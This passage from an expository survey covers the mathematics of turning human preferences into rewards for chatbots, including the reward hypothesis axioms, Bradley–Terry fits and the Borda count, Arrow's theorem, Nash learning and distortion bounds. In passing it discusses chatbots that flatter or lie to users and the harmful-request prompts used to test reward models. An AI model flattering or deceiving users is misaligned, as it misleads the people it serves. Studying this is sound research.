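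Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of the person pursuing it, so someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. This is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, but it is less useful to a developer who has only raters' behaviour to learn from.

### Rewards that add up over time

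The four axioms produce a score for a whole history, such as a complete conversation. A developer can always turn this into a reward for each step by calculating how much the step changed the score of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

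The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. Let t be the first exchange in a conversation, and let X and Y be two ways in which the conversation could continue. In terms of scores u, the axiom requires

u(t then X) − u(t then Y) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The condition allows the opening exchange to shrink the difference between the two continuations, but not to reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the condition entirely in terms of gambles, so it applies to a ranking before anyone has assigned numbers. For example, suppose γ(t) is 1 and a coin flip decides whether a user gets X or Y. She must not care whether the extra exchange t comes before X or before Y, even if t delays the continuation she prefers.

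If a ranking satisfies all five axioms, the score of a conversation is the reward for its first exchange plus γ times the score of the rest:

u(t then X) = r(t) + γ(t)u(X).

The converse also holds, so any goal that violates an axiom has no such reward. Suppose a chatbot has given a user the wrong train time. She would prefer a conversation in which it apologises to one in which it doesn't. But if the opening exchange already contains an apology, she would prefer that the rest of the conversation not include another. The opening reverses her preference between the two continuations, and no γ between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

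Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals of this kind. They consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of histories. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

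Consistent spelling is a similar task. Suppose a chatbot writes two paragraphs, and a developer accepts British or American spelling but not a mixture. Each paragraph's reward depends only on that paragraph, and the two rewards are added. British spelling earns b₁ in the first paragraph and b₂ in the second, and American spelling earns a₁ and a₂. Both consistent answers must beat both mixed ones, so b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂ must each be greater than b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. This is impossible because the two consistent totals and the two mixed totals have the same sum, a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂.

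Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 tasks for each setting, each defined by a randomly chosen set of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A developer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward for it.

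The usual remedy is to include more of the past in the current state. A language model's input already includes the conversation so far, and a reward model normally scores a complete answer, so it can reward consistent spelling. The limits matter more when developers score an answer sentence by sentence, or when a task is too long to fit in the reward model's input.

This remedy does not work for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which a designer accepts only one of two policies that differ just in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals because they take goals to be about outcomes, and the two policies have identical outcomes. Yet people do have preferences like this. If the woman was in the right about the quarrel, an honest chatbot and a flattering one would both tell her so, but she might still want the one that would have told her if she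 had been wrong. No score for the answer she received can record this preference. To find the difference, a developer would have to test both chatbots on quarrels in which the user was at fault.

Adding up rewards is a stronger assumption than memorylessness, which requires only that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that memorylessness and the first four axioms together give every step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. (Bowling and colleagues' γ is this multiplier with a ceiling of 1.) Suppose a user catches a chatbot in a lie. The chatbot loses 2 points, and its later advice is worth half as much because she no longer trusts it. Advice that would have been worth 10 points is now worth 5, so the conversation scores 3. A plain sum would give it 8 because it leaves out the damage to her trust.

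A plain sum requires a stronger condition, additivity, under which every multiplier equals 1. An even stronger condition makes the score depend only on where a history starts and ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess, where only the final result matters, and figure skating, where the whole performance matters. A homework assistant could fall into either group, but if only the right answer at the end matters, dictating it to a student is as good as teaching her to find it.

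### Answers that are neither better nor equal

Including the past in the state does not remove the need for completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that writing a goal as a reward requires rejecting incomparability, even between values as different as happiness and justice. They note that the mathematician Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of the person with the preferences. Aumann developed a version of utility theory without it.

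The standard case against completeness is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a blunt answer and a gentle one both tell the woman that she broke a promise. The blunt one is clearer, the gentle one is easier to take, and after reading both carefully she thinks neither is better. Someone then improves the blunt answer by rewriting a clumsy sentence, but she still doesn't think it is better than the gentle one. If the two original answers had been equally good, the improved blunt answer would have been better than the gentle one. So the original answers were not equally good, and neither was better than the other.

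A single scale cannot reproduce this pattern. If the gentle answer and the original blunt one both score 7, and the improved blunt one scores 7.1, then the improved one must rank above the gentle one. If the gentle answer and the original blunt one have different scores, one of them already ranks higher. Ignoring small gaps does not help either. A developer who treated differences of less than half a point as undecided would also have to treat the two blunt answers as undecided, although one of them is plainly better.

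Philosophers disagree about what the pattern means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two senses of "incommensurable." Some writers call two things incommensurable if one may be better but nobody can say by how much, as when oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal. Such things can still be ranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the word more strictly, for options that cannot be ranked because neither is better and they are not equally good. He thought that in such cases both options are rationally eligible and the person is left to choose.

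The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that such options can still be compared, because they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her argument, applied to this example, starts with a gentle answer so rambling that the blunt one is clearly better. We then improve the rambling answer in tiny steps until it becomes the good gentle answer. Chang holds that a tiny improvement in one respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. The blunt answer and the good gentle answer must therefore also be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. The disagreement between Raz and Chang does not help a developer, because a single scale can represent neither incomparability nor parity.

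Perhaps "better" is merely vague. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the objection that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. There may be no fact about whether the blunt answer is better, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) makes a similar objection to Chang's chain of tiny steps, comparing it to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

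Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and leave nothing important unresolved, whereas choosing between two careers that way would leave something out. Her reply fits careers better than chatbot answers, over which few people agonise. Elson's objection is strong, since Chang's argument depends on a long series of steps that each seem harmless.

Or perhaps one answer is better and the woman does not know which. If she is unsure how she will feel tomorrow, she may be unable to rank them, and rewriting a sentence would not resolve her doubt. This explanation is good when facts are missing, but less convincing for someone who has had plenty of both kinds of advice and knows how each affects her.

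Collecting more comparisons brings a developer closer to the truth only if the woman is ignorant. In that case there is a correct scale, and better evidence can bring the scores closer to it. If "better" is vague, many scales are equally acceptable and the developer has to pick one arbitrarily. If the answers are incomparable or on a par, no scale is correct.

The consequences can be large when training strongly favours high scores. Suppose raters split evenly between the gentle answer and the original blunt one, and rewriting one sentence of the blunt answer produces a version that 95% prefer to the original. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the first two answers equal scores and the improved one a score ln 19, or about 2.94, higher. It therefore predicts that 95% of raters would prefer the improved blunt answer to the gentle one, although raters who were torn before would probably still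 be torn. If the chatbot was initially equally likely to give either of these two answers, training with β = 3 makes the odds 19³, or 6,859, to 1 in favour of the improved blunt answer.

Comparing the improved answer directly with the gentle one would narrow the gap, and so would an equally polished gentle answer. But most answers in a training set appear in only one comparison.

Two numbers per answer can reproduce the woman's judgement. Suppose the gentle answer scores 9 for warmth and 6 for clarity, the original blunt answer scores 5 and 8, and the improved blunt answer scores 5 and 8.1. One answer counts as better only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one. The improved blunt answer is then better than the original, and neither is better or worse than the gentle answer.

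### One score or several

A public dispute began in 2021 over whether AI systems need more than one number. In "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a scalar reward. They imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but thought a single number could represent weighted combinations of them.

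Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that rewards should be vectors, with a separate number for each objective. They considered the pebble collector dangerous because it resembles the hypothetical machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They also argued that animals pursue several goals whose relative importance changes, since a hungry animal values food more and a thirsty one values water more. The two sides also disagreed about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues described methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, while Vamplew and colleagues answered that a single reward is just a vector of length one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about the reply, that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there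 is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Their main mathematical objection concerns weighted sums. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about mixing cleaning products in three ways, with these scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum, weight w on helpfulness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions with no warnings | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
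| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Partial help with a warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer might well want the third answer, but no weights will select it. With equal weights, the first two answers score 5 each and the third scores 4. Any other weights raise one of the first two above 5 and leave the third at 4. A developer adjusting the weights to find the right balance would see the chatbot jump straight from reckless to useless.

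Scoring each answer by the lower of its two numbers selects the third answer, and that score is also a single number. The example therefore shows a limit of linear weights, not of scalar reward as such. Silver and colleagues also listed risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent, so their claim was not restricted to linear weights. Vamplew and colleagues give a better example, lexicographic ordering, which ranks answers by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. No single scale can represent this ordering if both qualities vary continuously, although a developer with a finite list of answers can number them in order.

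Nonlinear rules have their own difficulty, because the result depends on whether the developer averages before or after applying the rule. A chatbot that flips a coin between full instructions and refusal averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. If the developer averages first and then takes the lower number, the coin flip scores 5 and beats partial help. If the developer scores each answer first and then averages, the coin flip scores 0. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note that a system trained on a ready-made scalar can optimise only the average of the per-answer scores. For this chatbot that is the right quantity, because each user gets a single answer and half of them would get dangerous instructions. Averaging first would suit a policy that concerns averages, like the safety limit that violated independence.

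They also note that when a task has many steps, developers may have to wait until the end to compute a nonlinear score, because a total that has passed a safety threshold can fall below it again later. The system then learns slowly because rewards are rare. This matters more for an agent that works for hours than for a single chatbot answer, which developers usually score only once it is complete.

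The lower-of-two rule also requires a decision about units. Suppose another answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Under the rule it gets 3, so it ranks below partial help, which scores 4 on both. If the developer doubles every safety score, the first answer gets 6 and partial help still gets 4, so the ranking reverses. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this, since doubling one scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But then a 10% gain in helpfulness always makes up for roughly a 10% loss of safety, and that is as much a judgement about value as choosing a weight.

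Vectors are still useful because developers can postpone that judgement. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a system with separate rewards can learn a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off. Someone can then choose among them when the system is in use, and choose again if priorities change. A system trained on one combined score has to be retrained on a new score. Training many separate policies would be expensive for large language models, so Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective, then blend the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants.

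Vectors also keep the trade-off visible. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a robot that could explain that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting someone. A system that received only the combined score could report only that going left scored higher. Separate scores would also let the assembly of users see how much accuracy their chatbot trades for approval, and object if it is too much.

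Vamplew, Foale and colleagues report that most existing multi-objective algorithms are efficient for only two to four objectives, while one widely used psychological theory lists ten basic human values. Developers also have to name the objectives and find data for each. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues try to learn both the separate rewards and the weights that different groups place on them. They ask each person which of two histories better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. They tested the method only on two artificial problems, and it assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. It also combines the rewards with linear weights, so no group's weights could select an option like partial help in the table.

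Vamplew, Foale and colleagues explain that a vector alone leaves many policies unranked, so algorithms often assume a utility function that turns each vector into one number. This restores completeness, because any two policies can then be compared. A developer can avoid this by leaving some choices open, for example by showing the woman both the blunt answer and the gentle one, or by asking which kind of advice she wants. She can then choose one without believing it is better.

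None of the axioms restricts what the ranking favours. If a ranking satisfies all five, so does its reverse, and the reward for the reverse is the original reward multiplied by −1. The mathematics applies equally to a chatbot that always prefers honest answers and to one that always prefers lies. It also doesn't settle whether a score should follow preferences, pleasure or something else, which is a question for the philosophical arguments.

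Completeness is the substantive assumption, because every scalar score requires it. Independence and continuity concern gambles, so a developer who only ranks a finite list of answers doesn't need them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which hardly anyone would defend as their own considered view. But when the woman has no view on how two answers compare, the score still assigns a comparison, and training treats it as hers.

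## Mathematical results on merging many people's preferences

Even when every rater can rank every answer, raters may disagree about the ranking. Most developers merge the raters' preferences by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all of their comparisons. This produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### The voting rule inside a Bradley–Terry fit

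Suppose five raters compare three answers to the woman who quarrelled with her sister. Answer A takes her side, B tells her kindly that she broke a promise first, and C makes the same point in one curt sentence. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
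|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But B has the highest average win rate, because all five raters prefer it to C. The Borda count ranks options by this average, so it puts B first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always gives the same order as the Borda count. "Unrestricted" means that every answer has its own score, which the fitting procedure can move freely. Suppose the developer compares every pair equally often. The procedure stops when no small change to any score would reduce the total penalty. Calculus shows that this happens when, for each answer X,

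average over Z of σ(r(X) − r(Z)) = average over Z of P(X over Z)

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for X, and the right side is X's actual average win rate. Both averages run over all the answers and count X against itself as half a win. For an answer with score t, the predicted average win rate is the average of σ(t − r(Z)), which rises with t. The scores therefore rank answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

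In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. More data would not fix this, because no three scores can reproduce all three win rates.

If the developer removes C from the pool, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4, although nobody has changed their mind. Training with β = 3 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 2.5 when the data include all three answers, but it multiplies the odds of A against B by about 3.4 when they include only A and B. Whether the chatbot learns to flatter therefore depends on whether C is included, even though C is nobody's favourite.

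This happens because the Borda count treats places in a ranking as if they measured strength of preference. The two candid raters put C between B and A, so B leads A by two places in each of their rankings, or four in total. The other three raters each put A one place ahead of B, or three in total. The number of answers between A and B depends on which answers the developer sampled, which has little to do with how strongly raters prefer one to the other.

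Ranking B first may still be a good result. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. B is nobody's last choice, while two of the five raters put A last. Critics object that such a rule rewards blandness. A developer could defend either preference. If the developer reduces each set of votes to its majority before fitting, the fit ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. This step looks like noise removal, but it moves A back to first place because A wins both of its contests.

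Raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the three who like A pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who want to influence a chatbot have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Why win rates hide how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value an answer without the grant, A, at 1 and an answer that mentions it, B, at 0.9. The other 20% need the money, so they value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 80% of comparisons. But B has the higher average value, at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 against 0.80 for A. The Bradley–Terry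 gap is ln 4 in favour of A, so with β = 3 training multiplies the odds of leaving out the grant by 64.

Now suppose that 80% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while 20% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. A again wins 80% of comparisons, but this time its average value is 0.98 and B's is 0.20. The two populations produce identical data, so the developer cannot tell from the win rates which one is using the chatbot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for every method of turning such comparisons into scores, there is some population for which the order of the scores differs from the order of average values.

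The problem is less severe when raters make mistakes. Let η measure how reliably a rater picks the answer they value more, so that the chance of picking A over B is σ(η × (value of A − value of B)). In the first population, A wins about 58% of comparisons when η = 10, but only 46% when η = 2. The ranking flips at about η = 5. Less reliable raters produce the better ranking here because people who barely care make more mistakes than people who care a lot, so the error rates reflect how much people care. A developer who trains raters to be perfectly consistent would lose this information.

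However, mistakes are an imperfect measure of how strongly people prefer an answer. The curve σ flattens out, so win rates understate large differences in value. Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates reliably identify the answer with the highest average value only if the chance of preferring an answer rises linearly with the difference in value, which it does not in the Bradley–Terry model.

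Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a standard fit orders answers by average value if each answer's value to a rater is its average value plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. That might hold when people choose between paraphrases based on minor differences in taste. It fails in the Pell Grant example, because users disagree far more about the answer that omits the grant than about the one that mentions it.

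Even when the majority and the average agree on a ranking, a Bradley–Terry fit can produce a different one. Suppose the three raters who prefer A in the quarrel example value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the two candid raters value them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.60 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.04 for C, and a majority supports the same order in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first.

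### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for merging individual rankings can meet all of the following conditions, which a developer might reasonably want. The rule should accept any combination of individual rankings and always produce a complete, transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. The group's ranking of X against Y should depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person's preferences should always prevail.

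The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, as removing C showed. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies that condition but may not produce a ranking. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. This circle is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, and it can arise even when each rater's own ranking is consistent.

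Preferences can still be merged under Arrow's theorem, but every rule must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Some are easy to do without. Suppose the possible answers run from flattering to blunt, and each rater likes an answer less the further it lies on either side of their favourite. Majority votes then never form a cycle, so a developer who is confident that preferences have this shape does not need a rule that handles other combinations. The five rankings in the first example have this shape. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using numerical strengths of preference, while the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. A developer can also stop asking for a ranking.

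### Answers that compete in a lottery

A chatbot can give different answers on different occasions, so it doesn't need a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over answers that no other set beats on average. One lottery beats another if, on average over answers drawn from each, more than half of raters prefer the first lottery's answer. In the three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one-third each. Compared with always answering A, it ties when it draws A, is preferred by two-thirds of raters when it draws C, and is preferred by one-third when it draws B, which averages to half. Any fixed answer would lose to one of the others by 2 to 1.

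By contrast, a Bradley–Terry fit to the same data gives all three answers equal scores, because each has an average win rate of one half. Training on these scores doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each answer, so one that gave answer A 90% of the time would continue to do so.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea of a lottery to whole chatbots. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer, without scoring either answer separately. They then train the chatbot against versions of itself, rewarding it more when the model predicts that more raters would prefer its answers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a chatbot that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time. With one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

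When one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. With the five raters, the woman would always get answer A, although two of the five rank it last and all five rank B first or second. College applicants would never hear about the Pell Grant. Nash learning drops the assumption that all answers lie on one scale, but it relies on the judgement that a 51% majority should settle a question as completely as a 99% majority, which many voters would contest.

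### How much value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a developer can lose by learning from comparisons. They define the distortion of a method as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted chatbot could achieve to the average value the trained chatbot achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The ratio in the Pell Grant example is 0.92/0.80, or 1.15, but the distortion is the largest ratio across all possible populations.

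The results assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, that all raters have the same η, and that every rater's values lie between 0 and 1. They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately, so they don't show how well a reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

Some loss is unavoidable when each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose one rater in ten values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other nine value A at 0 and every other answer at about 0.048. Suppose also that η = 4.6, so a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The raters as a group then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, and no method can use the data to tell A from the rest. A has an average value of 0.1, and each of the others about 0.043. If the list of answers is long, any method will usually pick one of the others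 and lose a factor of about 2.3.

In general, no method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.34 when η = 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues compare this limit with what existing methods guarantee, both when the chatbot can move as far as it likes from the starting model and when the developer limits the movement.

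| Method | Distortion with free movement | Distortion with limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D | At least D |
| Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation | Above D and at most D²; at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |

Nash learning reaches the limit because its opponents include the permitted chatbot with the highest average value, and the trained chatbot has to win at least half the votes against it. Converting that win rate into a statement about values introduces one factor of D. A standard fit compares each answer only with the pool of sampled answers, so the proof has to convert win rates into values twice, once for the chosen answer and once for the best one.

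The exponential result depends on an extreme case. Suppose people ask a chatbot for a dinner idea and η = 10. Nearly everyone values pasta at 1, salad at 0.1 and liver at 0, while one person in 5,000 values liver at 1 and the other two at 0. Liver beats pasta about 25 times in 100,000 and salad beats it about 22 times, so liver receives a higher score than salad if nearly all the comparisons involve pasta. If the starting model almost never suggests pasta and training can't change it much, training then pushes it towards liver. The average value of liver is 0.0002, which is 1/500 of salad's.

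For this to happen, pasta would have to appear in the comparison data tens of thousands of times more often than the other dishes, yet hardly ever in the chatbot's own answers. Such a mismatch is unlikely when developers collect comparisons from the model they are about to train, as they often do. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard methods can do when the comparison data matches the chatbot's answers. They also prove that the distortion of standard methods has no upper limit if the developer does not draw the two answers in a comparison independently. This result is more relevant in practice, because developers and public leaderboards often choose which pairs to compare.

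Low distortion guarantees only that average utility is reasonable. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is not enough when users differ, since a few may be made worse off so that the rest can gain. Measuring the average also requires a view on how one person's values compare with another's, which Robbins thought science could not settle. If η is the same for everyone, people who choose more consistently are treated as caring more. A user who wavers because they are distracted or reading in a second language would therefore count for less.

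### Near-duplicates and models that share parameters

Chatbots often produce many versions of the same answer, and these can change a Bradley–Terry ranking. In the example with five raters, B's average win rate is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. Suppose three paraphrases of A are added, and raters split evenly between any two of the four versions. A's average win rate is now 0.54 and B's is 0.52, so A leads. No rater has changed their view of the substance, but B is now compared with four versions of an answer that a majority prefers to it.

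According to Halpern and colleagues, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that standard reward learning has this weakness and proposed a remedy. They give each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other in the pool. Four versions of A then split roughly the weight that one version would have had. The remedy requires a measure of distance, and someone must decide which differences between answers it should count. B and C contain the same advice, so a measure based on content would treat them as near-duplicates, although every rater prefers the kind version. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that preferences change only slightly between nearby answers. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but near-duplicates can alter them too.

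A further problem is that a reward model calculates every score from shared parameters, so it can't set each answer's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting these models with Bradley–Terry or a broad family of similar methods can reverse a unanimous preference. A fit that sets each score independently never does this, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate.

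The following example shows how it can happen. Four answers have these points for warmth and clarity:

| Answer | Warmth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| W | 210 | 110 |
| X | 110 | 110 |
| Y | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 9 | 11 |

Three-quarters of the raters value a point of clarity twice as much as a point of warmth. The rest dislike a point of warmth twice as much as they like a point of clarity. Everyone prefers Z to Y, because Z is clearer and only slightly less warm. But if the developer fits the model to all six pairs, the model adds about 0.55 to the score for every hundred points of warmth and 0.29 for every hundred points of clarity, so Y scores higher than Z.

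W and X differ by a hundred points of warmth but are equally clear, and three-quarters of the raters prefer W. Large differences like this dominate the fit, while the one-point differences between Y and Z hardly affect it. In the fitted model, one point of warmth is worth almost two points of clarity, a trade no rater would accept. The gap between Y and Z is tiny in this example, and the theorem does not show how often reversals occur in real reward models, which usually also adjust their features during training. Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer models and found that reweighting the comparisons can restore unanimity.

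A reward model that represents each answer in more detail may not merge people's preferences better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and the second comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as a cycle. A more detailed representation reduces the first part, but it also lets the model distinguish more answers, which gives it more cycles to deal with.

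Their example is a cycle in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A crude model that treats A and C as identical gives them the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. A detailed model distinguishes all three, but its scores still can't match the data. A would have to score ln 2 more than B, B ln 2 more than C, and C ln 2 more than A. These differences would sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always sum to zero.

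In tests on artificial data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, Dong and colleagues found that the first kind of error fell and the second rose as they added detail. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level. This last finding needs care because a detailed model can always reproduce a crude one's scores by ignoring the extra detail, so more detail could not increase the total error if the fit were perfect and unrestricted. In the three-answer cycle, both models have the same best scores and the same total error. The firmer conclusion is that a better language model does not resolve disagreements between people by representing their answers more precisely.

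### Recording disagreement instead of averaging it away

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance of preferring A to B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. It might be who the rater is, or which instructions they received.

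They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons in which raters picked the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they picked the more harmless one. The researchers withheld which kind each comparison was. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, such as a request for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. A version of the new method that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores did so for 32% when the researchers used its average score, but for only 13% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With that second way of scoring, its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, against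 68% for the standard model.

The method worked because judging by helpfulness and judging by harmlessness gave the harmful answers conflicting scores, so their scores had a wide range and a very low bottom end. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores, so the effect on a chatbot is uncertain. The range also comes from the same comparisons as a standard score, so it cannot recover information about strength of preference that the comparisons lack. The method makes up for this by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores or for how scores combine.

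The range shows that people disagree but not whose objections should count, so a developer still has to choose which part of it to use. The average lets a large group outvote a small one, while the bottom 1% comes close to giving the small group a veto. A veto seems right for the stop sign. But if a few raters object to any mention of contraception, the same rule would favour an evasive answer over the medical information that most users wanted.

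### Asking each rater for more than one comparison

Much of the lost information is about individuals, so developers could ask each rater for more than one comparison. If raters choose between two answers once and split evenly, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly favour one answer and half the other. If developers repeat the question and raters do not remember their first choice, indifferent raters will contradict themselves about half the time, while raters with strong preferences will almost never do so.

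The same approach would help with the Pell Grant example. When η = 10, answer A wins about 58% of comparisons. If every user leaned slightly and equally towards A, about 49% would contradict themselves when asked twice, and 17% would choose B both times. With the actual mixture of users, about 31% would contradict themselves and 26% would choose B both times. The developer could see that a minority firmly wants the information, while many of the others hardly mind which answer they get.

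In practice people do remember, so the second question should concern a different pair. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the types of rater and how common each is, under assumptions that include preferences depending linearly on an answer's features. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can achieve something similar. The time they take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel, although they may take longer just because the text is long.

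Once developers know how strongly people feel, they have to choose a rule for combining those preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that is worth 2 to everyone with an answer that is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both answers have an average value of 2. Multiplying the values for one rater from each half favours the first answer by 4 to 3, because multiplication penalises inequality. A developer who cares only about the worst-off rater would also choose the first answer, even if the second were worth 100 to half the raters and still 1 to the rest. Single comparisons don't contain enough information to apply all these rules, so the choice between them stays hidden until developers have better data and must make it openly.

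## Studies of raters, their instructions and the research literature

Before combining people's preferences, a developer has to recruit raters, tell them what to look for and choose the answers they compare. Each of these decisions can change which answer gets the higher score. Yet researchers who train models on these scores rarely explain what the scores should measure.

### What alignment papers mean by value

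For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. To choose the 94, they started from four influential papers, including those that introduced InstructGPT and Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, choosing between two answers or "not applicable" for each question.

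One study of the research literature found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Of the papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% started from principles. The study also found that 91% did not name a particular group whose values the system should follow.

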